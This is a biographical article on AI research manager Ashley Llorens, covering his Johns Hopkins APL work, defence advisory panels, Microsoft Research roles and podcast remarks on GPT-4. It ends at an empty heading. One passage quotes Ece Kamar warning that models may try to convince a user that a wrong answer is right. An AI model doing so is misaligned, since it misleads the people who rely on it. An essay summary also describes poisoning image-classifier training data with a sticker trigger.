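# Ashley Llorens: career from Johns Hopkins APL to Microsoft Research

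## How did Llorens come to lead AI research at Johns Hopkins APL?

Ashley Llorens is an engineer and research manager in AI who joined Microsoft Research in 2021 and is a corporate vice president there. Before that, he spent his whole career at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), where he was the first head of the Intelligent Systems Center.

APL, in Laurel, Maryland, was founded in 1942 and employed about 8,700 people in 2024. It is the largest university-affiliated research center in the United States. These centers are not-for-profit laboratories that belong to universities and do long-term research for government sponsors, which in APL's case include the Department of Defense and NASA. Some of APL's research is classified, so an engineer's published papers may cover only part of their work.

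### From Illinois to Laurel

Llorens entered the University of Illinois in 1997 with little idea of what a computer engineering degree involved, according to *Alumnus finds simultaneous successes* (Dexter, 2017), a profile for the university's department of electrical and computer engineering. He was good at mathematics and science and liked playing with MS-DOS on his home computer. An early course on logic and transistors confirmed his choice of degree, and he also took advanced classes in philosophy and history. He received a bachelor's degree in computer engineering in 2001 and a master's in electrical engineering in 2003. His graduate work was in digital signal processing, which uses mathematics to extract information from recorded signals such as sound or radar.

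Llorens came to APL more or less by accident. As a master's student he won a GEM Fellowship, which pays for summer internships for students from minorities underrepresented in science and engineering. He had expected a placement at a well-known company and didn't realise what kind of place APL was, so he was at first dismayed at having to cross half the country to work at another university. "I was supposed to get my PhD, but I really enjoyed the internship," he told Dexter. He was drawn to the overlap between signal processing and APL's AI projects, and in 2003 he took a job there as a machine learning and signal processing engineer.

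He planned to stay only a few years, because he was also a hip-hop artist. As SoulStice, he released his first album in 2003 and made five studio albums in all. He also toured the United States, Europe and Japan. He did most of this in the evenings and on long weekends while working as an engineer. He told Dexter that he is a "nerdy engineer" among musicians and an artist among engineers, and that this range of experience lets him add something to any conversation.

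### Teaching a vehicle to listen

For roughly his first 15 years at APL, Llorens led technical teams that applied machine learning to "autonomous sensing" for the US armed services, according to ECE ILLINOIS's *2018 Young Alumni Achievement Award*. The term covers programs that interpret sensor data without a human analyst on hand. For example, an uncrewed undersea vehicle with an underwater microphone cannot send hours of sound back to shore for somebody to check, because radio travels badly through seawater. A program on board has to classify each noise as a ship, a whale or nothing of interest. With machine learning, engineers give the program many labelled recordings, and it learns a rule for telling these sounds apart, so they don't have to write one by hand.

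Llorens worked on a version of this problem with two APL colleagues. Peacock, Barsic and Llorens (2008), in *Advanced classification techniques for real-time signals in resource-constrained systems*, listed three difficulties that undersea vehicles share with similar systems:

- The signal of interest is a tiny share of the data. If one recording in a thousand contains a target, a program that always answers "no target" is right 99.9% of the time and useless.
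- No single property of the sound gives the target away, so a reliable classifier has to combine many weak clues.
- The vehicle has little computing power to spare.

They started with large margin classification, which treats each recording as a point in a space with many dimensions and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The side of the boundary on which a new recording falls determines its label.

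Peacock and colleagues changed the method by adding a penalty term to deal with the lopsided classes. Such a term usually penalizes a missed target more than a false alarm, so that the classifier doesn't default to "no target". They also trained the classifier in repeated rounds towards a sparse solution, one with few active parts, and fitted it to a fixed limit on computation. Finally, they tried what they called featureless classification, in which the program takes in the signal with little or no prior reduction. This reduces the time engineers spend designing measurements by hand, and they reported that it could also make the classifier more robust. They demonstrated the techniques on well-studied public data that resembled what a vehicle would collect, which is a reasonable first test but doesn't measure performance at sea.

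The computer-science bibliography *Ashley J. Llorens* lists at least 18 papers by Llorens between 2005 and 2024. Those from 2011 to 2014 appeared at conferences on acoustics, information fusion and machine learning for signal processing. From 2019 on, the list shifts to general AI venues.

The US Navy sent Llorens letters of commendation for his technical contributions, and APL gave him an award for innovation for government purposes. He also received a Modern-Day Technology Leader award at the Black Engineer of the Year Awards. In October 2018, his old department's alumni board gave him its Young Alumni Achievement Award, which is for graduates under 40, ECE ILLINOIS reported in *Six alumni honored at 2018 Alumni Awards Banquet*.

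That award was partly for work outside the laboratory. In 2014 Llorens became chair of the Johns Hopkins Diversity Leadership Council, which promotes inclusion across the university. Under him, the council began awarding Diversity Innovation Grants to staff, students and faculty. By the time of the award, the council had given more than $100,000 to projects including an exhibit on the role of Black people at Johns Hopkins and a conference on gay rights in US foreign policy.

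### The Intelligent Systems Center

By August 2017 Llorens was chief of the Intelligent Systems Center (ISC), APL's centre for machine learning, robotics and neuroscience. The ISC's exact opening date is unclear, but Microsoft's *Ashley Llorens* calls him its "founding director" and MIT Technology Review's *Ashley Llorens* calls him its "founding chief".

APL already had people working on AI for defence, space and health sponsors. Johns Hopkins APL's *Intelligent Systems at APL* describes the Intelligent Systems Center (ISC) as the focal point for that work, responsible for hosting shared projects and technology, finding partners inside and outside APL, and looking after the laboratory's AI strategy. The job was therefore as much coordination as research. Johns Hopkins APL's *Intelligent Systems Center* defines intelligent systems as agents that perceive their surroundings, choose a course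 of action, stay within a set of acceptable actions, and team up with humans or other agents on a mission that humans have specified.

APL set out its long-term aims in an AI technology roadmap with four strands. "Autonomous perception", the closest to Llorens's earlier work, covers systems that make sense of a scene and pick out what matters to the mission. The decision-making strand covers systems that combine human and artificial intelligence to choose and carry out actions faster and more accurately than people can. Another covers machines that understand what a human teammate intends. "Safe and assured operation" covers systems that withstand messy real-world conditions and deliberate attack, can reason about ethics, and are "guaranteed to pursue goals that remain aligned with human intent". Nobody knew how to guarantee this for a system that learns, so it was a research ambition for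 the coming decades.

The projects were more practical. In an August 2020 slide talk, *Intelligent Systems at Johns Hopkins APL*, Llorens (2020) presented an AI-enabled handshake as an example of machines working with people up close, and teams of autonomous robots as an example of machines working at a distance. He also covered automatic target recognition and the pairing of crewed craft with uncrewed boats and aircraft. The centre also developed L2Explorer, which APL researchers use to test "lifelong learning", a program's ability to keep adapting as conditions change. Johns Hopkins APL's overview of its AI work lists L2Explorer alongside larger, laboratory-wide efforts such as the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. In those trials, eight research teams pitted their AI pilots against one another in simulated air combat for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research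 funder.

### A chess game with hidden pieces

One project from these years, reconnaissance blind chess, has an unusually clear public record because APL turned it into a contest. In this chess variant, created at APL, players cannot see their opponent's pieces. Before each move, a player chooses a small area of the board and learns what is there. The opponent does not learn where the player looked.

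Ordinary chess programs search ahead from a known position. In this game, a program has to track every position that could be real, decide where to look to rule out the most important ones, and choose a move that works across the rest. The two players also have little common knowledge, because each has seen different things. A drone or submarine with one sensor and too much to watch faces a similar problem.

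APL ran the first international Reconnaissance Blind Chess competition at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference. Llorens gave the overview of the game in the presentation there, *Reconnaissance Blind Chess competition* (Llorens, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). *The First International Competition in Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Gardner, Lowman and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, reports the results. Twenty-two programs took part. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *RBC Tournament History*, the winner, StrangeFish, won 464 games, lost 40, and had a winning record against every other entrant. LaSalle Bot came second with 444 wins and 60 losses.

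Lopsided scores like these show that some programs handled hidden information far better than others, but not that the best one played well in absolute terms. A program can beat a weak field and still have a flaw that a cleverer opponent would exploit. Three years later, at the 2022 tournament, 18 programs played 9,180 games and the winner outperformed all of the previous year's entrants. Even so, the organisers wrote in *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS* that a practical algorithm that no opponent could exploit "remains unknown".

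### Three defence panels

In March 2019 APL announced that Llorens, its ISC chief, had joined three advisory groups on AI and national security. bdpatoday (2019) reprinted the press release, Johns Hopkins APL's *APL's Chief of Intelligent Systems Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence*, under the same title. In it, Llorens spoke openly about the benefit to the laboratory, saying the appointments would let APL join the national debate while "helping to guide our sponsors' thinking and investments". An APL manager on a defence panel was advising, in part, the people who pay for APL's research. That is normal for a university-affiliated research center, which exists to give the government technical advice, but it is useful context for his comments about the panels.

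The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked its task force how the United States should respond to the national security challenges of AI. Llorens was one of 22 members. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who was also a senior fellow at APL, chaired the group with Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud. Other members included Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI. Llorens saw his role as explaining the Defense Department's particular needs in technology and policy, and he valued the early view of work at universities and in Silicon Valley. CNAS's *Ashley J. Llorens* also credits him, with Michael Horowitz, Kara Frederick and Elsa Kania, on a piece called *American Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

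The panel closest to his own engineering work was the Defense Science Board's Task Force on Counter Autonomy. The board is a committee of civilian experts that advises the Defense Department, and APL's director, Ralph Semmel, was a member. By late 2018, Llorens had advised the board on studies of autonomy and counter-autonomy. Counter-autonomy means defeating an adversary's autonomous systems while protecting one's own against the same methods. The task force had to assess current and long-term US capabilities for this on land, at sea, undersea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense who commissioned the study, wrote that the global spread of autonomy was causing "economic, social and military disruption".

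Llorens described the work as making America's own AI-enabled systems more robust while countering an opponent's use of the same technology. These two goals can conflict. If an engineer finds a pattern that makes an enemy's image classifier mistake a truck for a tree, the US classifier may well have the same weakness, and an adversary can look for it too. Llorens expected the task force to form a hypothesis about the technical threats and then recommend ways to close the most serious gaps.

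Llorens was also appointed to a committee of the Naval Studies Board, part of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine. Its classified study was about "data warfare", meaning how US naval forces can keep operating when an adversary tries to cut off or corrupt the data they depend on. The committee was also to examine how far AI could make the Navy's decisions faster and more flexible than its opponents'. Llorens saw the main question as how the Navy could gather data from military, commercial and open sources and get it to the right people in time to help them decide.

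During the same period, he wrote and gave interviews for a general audience about human and machine intelligence, including an interview with the science broadcaster Bill Nye, according to Microsoft's *News & features*.

### Can anyone vouch for an autonomous system?

Protecting one's own systems from attack is part of a wider problem that engineers call assurance, which means having good grounds to believe that a system will behave acceptably in the conditions where people will use it. Llorens represented APL as one of seven organisers of a workshop series on assurance, chaired by Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin. Participants met in October 2019 to collect problems and in February 2020 to review existing research. They discussed the draft conclusions at a third event.

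*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) presents 13 findings. The headline finding is: "No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance." The explanation beneath it is milder and more believable: a lack of assurance *may* make development too expensive, delay adoption or lead to catastrophe, and it *can* cancel out the expected benefits.

Topcu and colleagues wrote that an assurance argument holds only in its context, meaning the environment, assumptions and threats the engineers had in mind. Autonomous systems work in open environments that change, sometimes abruptly, and that may contain adversaries. A certificate that was sound on the day of testing can therefore become unsound even if nobody changes the system. They concluded that the field has to fundamentally rethink assurance, because the established methods were developed for simpler machines.

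Even writing down what such a system should do is hard. Engineers would like it to always take the same action in the same state, so that they can trace a failure to its cause, but some circumstances call for calculated risks in return for better performance. The paper did not settle how to balance such demands, and identified the lack of clear, usable requirements as a major bottleneck for verification.

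They also worried that strict government requirements might keep the public safe now but stifle innovation, while loose ones would expose people to immediate harm. Their main recommendation was that research sponsors coordinate a national network of institutes on autonomy, which would bring together universities, companies and government agencies and give policymakers an objective source of information. The group was mostly academics, so its call for new research institutes is unsurprising, but its complaint that the United States had no national research programme on assurance was specific and easy to check.

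### Learning from the worst runs

A later paper with former APL colleagues addressed one part of the assurance problem. Llorens was at Microsoft when it appeared, but his four co-authors were at Johns Hopkins, three of them at APL, and the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy funded the work.

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards over an episode, and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions. Standard methods maximise the average total reward, so an agent that does very well in most episodes but fails disastrously in a few may score as well as one that is steadily good.

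The authors replaced the average with a more general objective:

J(θ) = ∫ u(r) · d/dr [ w(P(r)) ] dr

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters and r is the total reward of an episode. P(r) is the share of episodes that end with a reward of r or less, u turns reward into utility, and w is a weighting function. If u and w leave their inputs unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary average. Other choices of w make bad or good episodes count more. The form comes from cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people value gains and losses differently and give extra weight to extreme outcomes.

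To train an agent on this objective, the authors had to estimate how a small change in θ would alter the objective. They ran a batch of episodes, 30 in their experiments, and sorted them from worst to best. They then made the usual policy update, but multiplied the contribution of episode i out of N by w′(i/N) + w′((i−1)/N), where w′ is the slope of the weighting function. The full derivation also contains terms that mix the reward of one episode with the actions of another. The authors proved that these terms average out to zero, so dropping them makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it.

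Their "pessimistic" weighting was w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and η sets the degree of pessimism. At η = 0.5, an episode at the tenth percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the ninetieth.

Markowitz and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards. They trained each agent from five random starting points in six environments, which combined two robots with three tasks. With η = 0.5, pessimistic agents earned more total reward and incurred lower penalties for accidents than two standard methods in five of the six environments. In the sixth, they needed a milder setting, η = 0.25, to do so. When the researchers also limited penalties, pessimistic agents collected more positive reward than every rival method at the same penalty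 level in all six environments. Training was slower than with a standard method, by 13% without the limit and 16% with it.

Pessimism raises the total reward partly by encouraging exploration. Stressing bad episodes pushes the agent away from failure before it has settled on a strategy, so its behaviour stays varied for longer. Exploration can't be the full explanation, because one rival method explored even more and still earned less. The researchers think the focus on failure also helps directly, because once the agent fixes its worst weakness, it turns to the next worst. Optimistic agents kept improving at what they already did well.

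This is a good result for a training method, but it falls well short of assurance in the workshops' sense. All the tests were in simulation. The cost limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a robot that meets it can still have a bad accident on any one run.

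## What has he done at Microsoft Research since 2021?

Llorens left APL for Microsoft Research (MSR) in January 2021. Rick Rashid founded MSR in 1991 as Microsoft's research division. According to AI Engineer's *Microsoft Research*, it does fundamental research in computing, AI and science, and shares models, datasets and software for others to build on. One example is Aurora, an AI model for weather and other Earth systems.

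Unlike APL, MSR belongs to a company that sells products, so its managers have to consider what research does for both Microsoft and science. In his jobs there, Llorens has mostly worked to connect researchers with the company and the scientific community.

MSR had a reason to want such connections when he arrived. *Research at Microsoft 2021* (Microsoft Research, 2021) said that over 30 years the division had broadened its aims from advancing computing to also working on problems such as climate change and unequal access to healthcare. It called these problems "too large for any single organization to meet alone" and said that MSR needed partners in universities, governments, businesses and local communities. Microsoft held its first Research Summit that year, a virtual event for people inside and outside the company. Llorens shared the plenary session *Industrial Research in the 21st Century*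 with Peter Lee, then the corporate vice president in charge of research and incubations (Llorens and Lee, 2021).

### His titles

Llorens took up three titles at once in January 2021, and Microsoft has changed them at least twice since.

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Vice president, distinguished scientist and managing director, Microsoft Research Outreach |
| By August 2024 | Corporate vice president and managing director, Microsoft Research |
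| By September 2026 | Corporate vice president and managing director, Microsoft Research Accelerator |

Microsoft probably promoted Llorens to corporate vice president between January and August 2024. It still listed him as a vice president and distinguished scientist in January, when he gave the *Closing Remarks and Announcements* at an online Microsoft Research event (Llorens, 2024). By August, the speaker listing for that talk showed the new title.

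The Accelerator already existed by May 2024, when the job board Jobijoba carried a Microsoft advertisement for a senior programme manager on the Accelerator team in Cambridge, England. Llorens may therefore never have been a corporate vice president "of Outreach", since no known listing combines that title with "Outreach".

His title last changed between March and September 2026. In March, Microsoft already described him as the leader of the Accelerator, but still gave his title as managing director of Microsoft Research. The new title might be a tidier label for the same job, or it might reflect a narrower one. His 2022 biography for MIT Technology Review said he drove "global strategy and culture" across all of MSR's laboratories, but his 2026 Microsoft profile doesn't mention this.

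### What Outreach and the Accelerator do

Outreach and the Accelerator have a lot in common. Outreach handled MSR's dealings with the rest of Microsoft and with scientists elsewhere, according to an early biography of Llorens on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. It also paid for joint research projects and tried to bring a more diverse range of people into research careers. The Accelerator still works with people inside and outside the company, but Microsoft now puts investment first, with the Accelerator funding programmes and projects that take research "from ideas to impact".

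Evelyne Viegas, a technical advisor in the Accelerator, works on the beginning of what Microsoft calls the innovation lifecycle. She first looks at what researchers outside the company are doing. She then turns a few promising opportunities into joint projects, which the partners test through experiments, according to Microsoft Research's *Evelyne Viegas*. Colleagues such as the programme manager in the Cambridge advertisement work nearer the end of the lifecycle, helping to "scale out" MSR's more ambitious inventions.

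Microsoft does not publish a clear list of what Llorens's organisation runs, so people can easily credit him with programmes that belong to MSR as a whole. Of the two best-known programmes that might be his, one has a fairly good link to his team and the other a weak one.

### Access to large models for academics

The better candidate is Accelerate Foundation Models Research (AFMR), which gives academics access to large-scale AI models. Viegas has been its public voice. She said in Microsoft Research's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* that, as a researcher in natural language processing, she was at first excited by the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Then she began to worry that people outside industry would not have access to the technology, which could slow academic research. Training such a model costs far more than a university department can normally spend, and using one heavily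 is also expensive.

Microsoft Research launched AFMR, a grant programme for academics, in April 2023. Applicants send in proposals, and those Microsoft selects can use models that run on Azure, its cloud computing service. By the time Microsoft published *AI for all*, the programme covered 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, in subjects including astronomy, education, healthcare, law and design.

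Most of the known support is computing time. At the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), Mohan Zalake received $20,000 in Azure credits to study AI "digital twins" of doctors in patient care, according to UIC's *Mohan Zalake receives support from Microsoft Accelerating Foundation Model Research (AFMR) initiative*. If all 200 projects received that much, the total would be $4 million, but awards may well have varied. Credits cost Microsoft less than their face value, and researchers who use them get used to its platform.

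A smaller pilot added cash grants. Microsoft Research's *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* named ten recipients at historically Black colleges and universities and Hispanic-serving institutions. One recipient, Xiang (Susie) Zhao of Alabama A&M University, planned to work on responsible AI. Zhao's award was $50,000 plus credits, according to NNPA's *Zhao will use $50,000 grant for collaborative AI research*, so the pilot probably cost about half a million dollars in cash. It resembles the diversity grants that Llorens helped start at Johns Hopkins, but there is no evidence that the idea was his.

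AFMR has led to peer-reviewed papers, which Microsoft Research collects on the programme's site. It's harder to say how much of that work would have happened anyway. This kind of access is also limited, because academics using a closed model can only send prompts and study the answers. That is enough for an experiment on teaching or patient care, but not for examining the model's internal workings or finding out what went into its training.

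Llorens's role in AFMR is unclear. Viegas was a senior director of research engagement when she spoke about the programme, and her later profile lists her in the Accelerator. AFMR is therefore very likely part of his organisation's work, but this doesn't show that he designed it or chose the recipients.

### The Microsoft Research Fellowship

Microsoft Research already had several fellowships when Llorens arrived. In 2021 it gave its PhD Fellowship to more than 40 students. It also ran separate awards for new faculty and for doctoral students from groups underrepresented in computing. Around 2023 it said it was looking for new ways to invest in academic partnerships, and it announced a programme for scholars who study AI and society.

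The current Microsoft Research Fellowship is open to faculty, postdocs and PhD students. Microsoft's researchers set the questions in a published list of "research challenges", which names the people running each challenge and describes the kind of applicant they want. For one challenge, on how firms in developing countries make decisions about AI and employment, they wanted a mid-career academic who knew the economics of organisations. Candidates submit their own proposals. For 2026, Microsoft Research took applications from November 4 to December 16, 2025, and scheduled its decisions for February 27.

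Microsoft Research lists 19 fellows for 2026, 16 of them PhD students. It also lists 14 "fellowship advisors", usually professors at a fellow's university. Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford are using ideas from psychological testing to evaluate generative AI. Camilla Ancona and Maurizio Porfiri of New York University are working on AI for planning clean electricity. The fellows have had less than a year, so it is too early to judge their results.

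This arrangement gives Microsoft outside help with problems it has already chosen. Academics get collaborators who know the subject and may have better computing resources, but they give up some freedom to choose their research questions.

The Fellowship's link to Llorens is thin. Ogbemi Ekwejunor-Etchie of the Accelerator is an additional collaborator on a challenge about AI in the Global South, according to Microsoft Research, and is one of five Microsoft leads on a project about models that handle several kinds of data. The other four come from across MSR. On this evidence, the Fellowship is a division-wide programme to which Llorens's staff contribute.

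### A healthcare coalition

Llorens also has some connection to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Coalition (AI3C), which Microsoft announced with US health, educational and research organisations. It aimed to speed up the development and adoption of AI in healthcare. Microsoft's collection of news about Llorens includes two articles about the coalition, which suggests that he spoke for it or helped to set it up. His exact role is unclear, and so is what the coalition achieved.

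### The 2026 changes at Microsoft Research

Much of the leadership around Llorens changed in 2026. In March, Igor Tsyganskiy became executive vice president of MSR, GeekWire reported. He replaced Peter Lee, who had led the division since September 2022. Tsyganskiy also remained Microsoft's global chief information security officer.

Lee became president of Microsoft Science, a post he said would let him do less management and more technical work, at first on AI simulations of patients and laboratories. He held it only briefly before Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky to depart*, reported on October 1 that he was leaving the company. Lee told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that he plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI.

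Herrera described the move as part of a wave of senior departures as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, focuses the company on AI for business customers and the cloud. Herrera did not name Llorens among the departing executives.

MSR also lost its AI Frontiers lab to Microsoft AI, a separate and much larger organisation that builds the company's own models. It announced the move in *AI Frontiers* on September 14, describing Microsoft AI as "a natural fit" for the lab. The lab had produced the Phi family of small language models and AutoGen, a framework for getting AI agents to work together. Llorens once hosted a podcast also called AI Frontiers.

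John Langford, one of the lab's founders, disagreed. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he wrote that the lab had about 50 people and that Microsoft had moved them without their consent. He said the leaders of Microsoft AI believed in making models bigger and had little interest in research. Langford left Microsoft and wrote that every other member of the lab's founding leadership seemed to have reached a similar conclusion.

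Langford had considered returning to MSR but said he stayed away because he saw little chance that research done there would be put to real use, and because he thought MSR no longer honored the basic understanding that people who do good work will be treated well. He has an obvious grievance and gives only one side of the story, but he was there and is specific about what went wrong.

His first reason bears on Llorens's job, because the Accelerator exists to get research into use. But Langford does not mention Llorens or the Accelerator, and he mainly complained that he could not interest Microsoft AI in new methods. A team inside MSR may have little power over that. If other product groups are equally uninterested, the Accelerator will struggle to get research adopted, however well Llorens runs it.

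Tsyganskiy's first statement was more encouraging for the Accelerator. He said that MSR had to keep doing breakthrough research and "translate these advances into real-world impact", which is close to how Microsoft describes Llorens's organisation. New research heads tend to say such things, so the statement is weak evidence. The only visible change for Llorens is the new wording of his title, which nothing public links to Tsyganskiy's arrival. Microsoft does not appear to have announced any change in Llorens's post since September.

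### Advising governments again

Llorens has broadened the advisory work he began on defence panels at APL. The White House nominated him to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts, according to *Creating and using AI responsibly with Ashley Llorens*, an interview on the Illinois public radio show The 21st. He has also advised the US Department of Energy.

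His longest known appointment in these years was to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). The Department of Commerce named the committee's first 27 members from public nominees on April 14, 2022, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published that announcement, provides the committee's administrative support.

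The committee, established under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, advises the President and the office that coordinates federal work on AI. Its subjects include American competitiveness, the state of the science, the effect of AI on work, and whether the government divides its AI funding sensibly. It can publish findings and recommendations, but it can't make rules, spend money on programmes or force an agency to follow its advice.

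Many of the members worked for companies with a direct interest in that advice. Besides Llorens, they included people from Google, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA and Salesforce, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had served with Llorens on the CNAS task force. Others came from universities, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and research groups such as Data & Society. The members of a committee like this know a great deal about the technology, but those from outside the industry need to notice when a recommendation suits the industry.

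NAIAC held 22 meetings between May 2022 and September 2024. Its recommendations on safety came mostly in a burst in late 2023:

- In October it recommended new institutional structures to support safer AI systems. It also called on the government to apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in a way that respects people's rights.
- In November it recommended adverse event reporting to catch emerging risks. Medicine and aviation have long used this approach, in which people report harms and near misses so that somebody can spot a pattern.
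- In December it made recommendations on setting up the AI Safety Institute at NIST.

Further findings and recommendations on AI safety followed in 2024. Another committee paper from October 2023, *Generative AI Away from the Frontier*, dealt with the less advanced models that many people and businesses use.

The same month, NAIAC published a set of findings on AI's potential future risks and a statement on AI and existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. It classed both documents as "non-decisional", so neither was a formal recommendation to the President.

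The committee issued recommendations in 2024 called *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress*, and separate findings on how AI could do more good in science and medicine. These subjects are close to Llorens's work at Microsoft. AFMR, for example, also aims to speed up discovery in the natural sciences.

Llorens belonged to two working groups of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), according to the committee. One, on "AI Futures", covered preparedness, opportunities and competitiveness, and the other covered rights, trust and safety. He chaired neither. The committee issued its recommendations as a body and did not say which members had drafted them, so none should be treated as his personal view.

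Microsoft's profile of Llorens still said in September 2026 that he "currently serves" on NAIAC, which is probably out of date. The committee gave his term as April 2022 to April 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce says members can serve a second three-year term if the Secretary agrees, but there is no sign of an announcement that Llorens received one.

It is also unclear whether the committee still meets or advises anyone. It may still formally exist, since four members who joined in September 2024 have terms that run until September 2027.

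## What has he said in public about AI?

Most of what Llorens has said at length about AI comes from two periods. In 2019 and 2020, as head of APL's Intelligent Systems Center, he explained machine learning to general audiences. In 2023 and early 2024, he hosted AI Frontiers, a podcast where he interviewed Microsoft Research colleagues about GPT-4 and other large-scale models. Microsoft Research released the first episode on March 23, 2023, the month OpenAI announced GPT-4.

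His public remarks from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Doug Burger hosted Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, which opened a new podcast series in March 2026.

As an interviewer, Llorens mostly asked questions and seldom said whether he agreed with the answers. He also had a professional stake in AI. He told listeners that he and his colleagues had evaluated GPT-4 and supported its integration into Microsoft's products.

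### How machines learn

In April 2019 Llorens showed podcast host Dan LeDuc around the ISC for The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Scientists at Work* (2019). He used ISaaC, a humanoid robot that students built from 3D-printed parts, to illustrate the ISC's idea of an intelligent system as one that can perceive, decide, act and team up with others.

He said he was describing an aspiration. That day ISaaC was only labelling objects on a table, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. LeDuc asked whether a stuffed unicorn, which was new to ISaaC, would get a question mark. "Actually, a question mark would be progress," Llorens replied. ISaaC could recognize 100 or 200 kinds of object and would probably pick the closest match. He considered the ability to say "I don't know" a sign of intelligence. He also said ISaaC would describe a diaper as something that "makes you happy" because of its association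 with babies, which he called pattern matching and not yet reasoning.

A year later he turned these ideas into an argument in *Machines Are Learning, Too—But Not Like Us*, a 2020 essay for Pew's magazine *Trend*. In ordinary programming, he wrote, a developer gives the computer exact instructions for turning inputs into outputs, as in tax software. This doesn't work for a self-driving car's camera, because nobody knows how to write rules that reliably turn hundreds of thousands of pixels into the names of objects. So developers let the machine in effect program itself from labelled photos.

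People still choose the photos and the labels, however, so their choices shape what the machine learns. Llorens imagined a developer who wants to recognise vehicles in Chicago and goes out on a sunny day to photograph them. Several things could go wrong:

- The photos show city traffic in good light. That bias may be harmless in Chicago, but the program could fail on a country road full of tractors.
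- If every sedan in the photos happens to be red, the program will treat redness as part of being a sedan. In a program that decides who gets a home loan, a similar accidental pattern could reinforce deep inequities.
- An attacker could add a skull and crossbones to half the sedans and label them as fire hydrants. Afterwards, a car with that sticker could "vanish in plain sight".

More varied photos would help with the first two problems, but Llorens thought data alone would never fully solve them. He described two other approaches. Some researchers were building knowledge of language, geometry and physics into learning algorithms, which might let a program explain its decisions and accept corrections in conversation. Others wanted to copy the structure of the brain more closely. Llorens worried that nobody could understand an algorithm as complex as a brain, with its 100 trillion connections,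 and asked whether people could ever reliably teach, test and trust one.

His main proposal was that people's ability to teach machines should advance as fast as machines' ability to learn. He cited fatal accidents with self-driving cars as evidence that learning was already ahead, and asked what "final exams" a system should pass before it drives or performs surgery. This is a sensible aim, but he didn't say what developers should do if teaching keeps falling behind, including whether they should slow the machines down.

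### GPT-4 as a "phase change"

In these years Llorens told LeDuc he wasn't sure completely general intelligence would arrive in his lifetime, and wrote in Trend that humanlike intelligence was "well beyond the limits of our current technology".

He sounded very different by March 2023, when he opened the first AI Frontiers episode by calling GPT-4 and the models that would follow it "a phase change in the decades-long pursuit of artificial intelligence". His guest was Sébastien Bubeck, whose team had tested GPT-4 before its release. Bubeck described asking it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams with code, and being amazed that it assembled the horn, tail and legs. Llorens said he'd had a similar reaction and felt he was "interacting with a real intelligence", according to Microsoft Research's transcript.

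In an April 2023 episode from Microsoft Research, Llorens told Ece Kamar, then deputy director of MSR's Redmond lab, that he had tested GPT-4 on a question from his old field. He had asked how far away he could hear an underwater sound in the ocean. The model replied that it needed more information, such as the temperature, which affects the speed of sound in water. It suggested a sonar array, made its own assumptions and gave an answer. Llorens called the reasoning "breathtaking" and said he knew that nobody had explicitly trained the model to do this.

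Llorens's story is weak evidence of reasoning, because GPT-4 may have learned from textbooks on underwater acoustics and Llorens didn't say whether its final answer was right. Still, the model had pointed out gaps in its knowledge, which was the progress he had hoped for in ISaaC. Kamar warned that models could not do this reliably. She said they had a poor understanding of the limits of their knowledge and might try to convince a user that a wrong answer was right.

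Llorens was less convincing when he compared GPT-4 to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Bubeck had said that GPT-4 was superhuman at coding and sometimes labelled data better than people, and Llorens saw a similarity because "you kind of leave the human training data behind". But GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word in text, most of it written by people.

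He was more careful about why models were improving. Later in 2023 he told Ahmed Awadallah, who works on making large models more efficient, that he had often shown audiences charts of the growth in models, datasets and computing budgets. He said in the Microsoft Research episode that "a rapidly evolving frontier of experimental science" lay behind the general idea of scale.

Awadallah's account supports this. OpenAI's research in 2020 suggested that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times bigger and use twice the data. Less than two years later, the Chinchilla paper recommended dividing the extra computing power evenly between model size and data. Developers then found that training small models on even more data was worthwhile, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llorens added that these scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the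 next word, while people care about how well it reasons or summarises a document.

He was also wary of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He told Bubeck that the term in lower case was a fair description of systems that were becoming more general, but that with capital letters it was "almost like a sacred cow", a goal that AI researchers pursued dogmatically. He asked whether a better long-term goal would be AI that complements people. Bubeck thought the whole research community should decide that.

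### How would anyone measure it?

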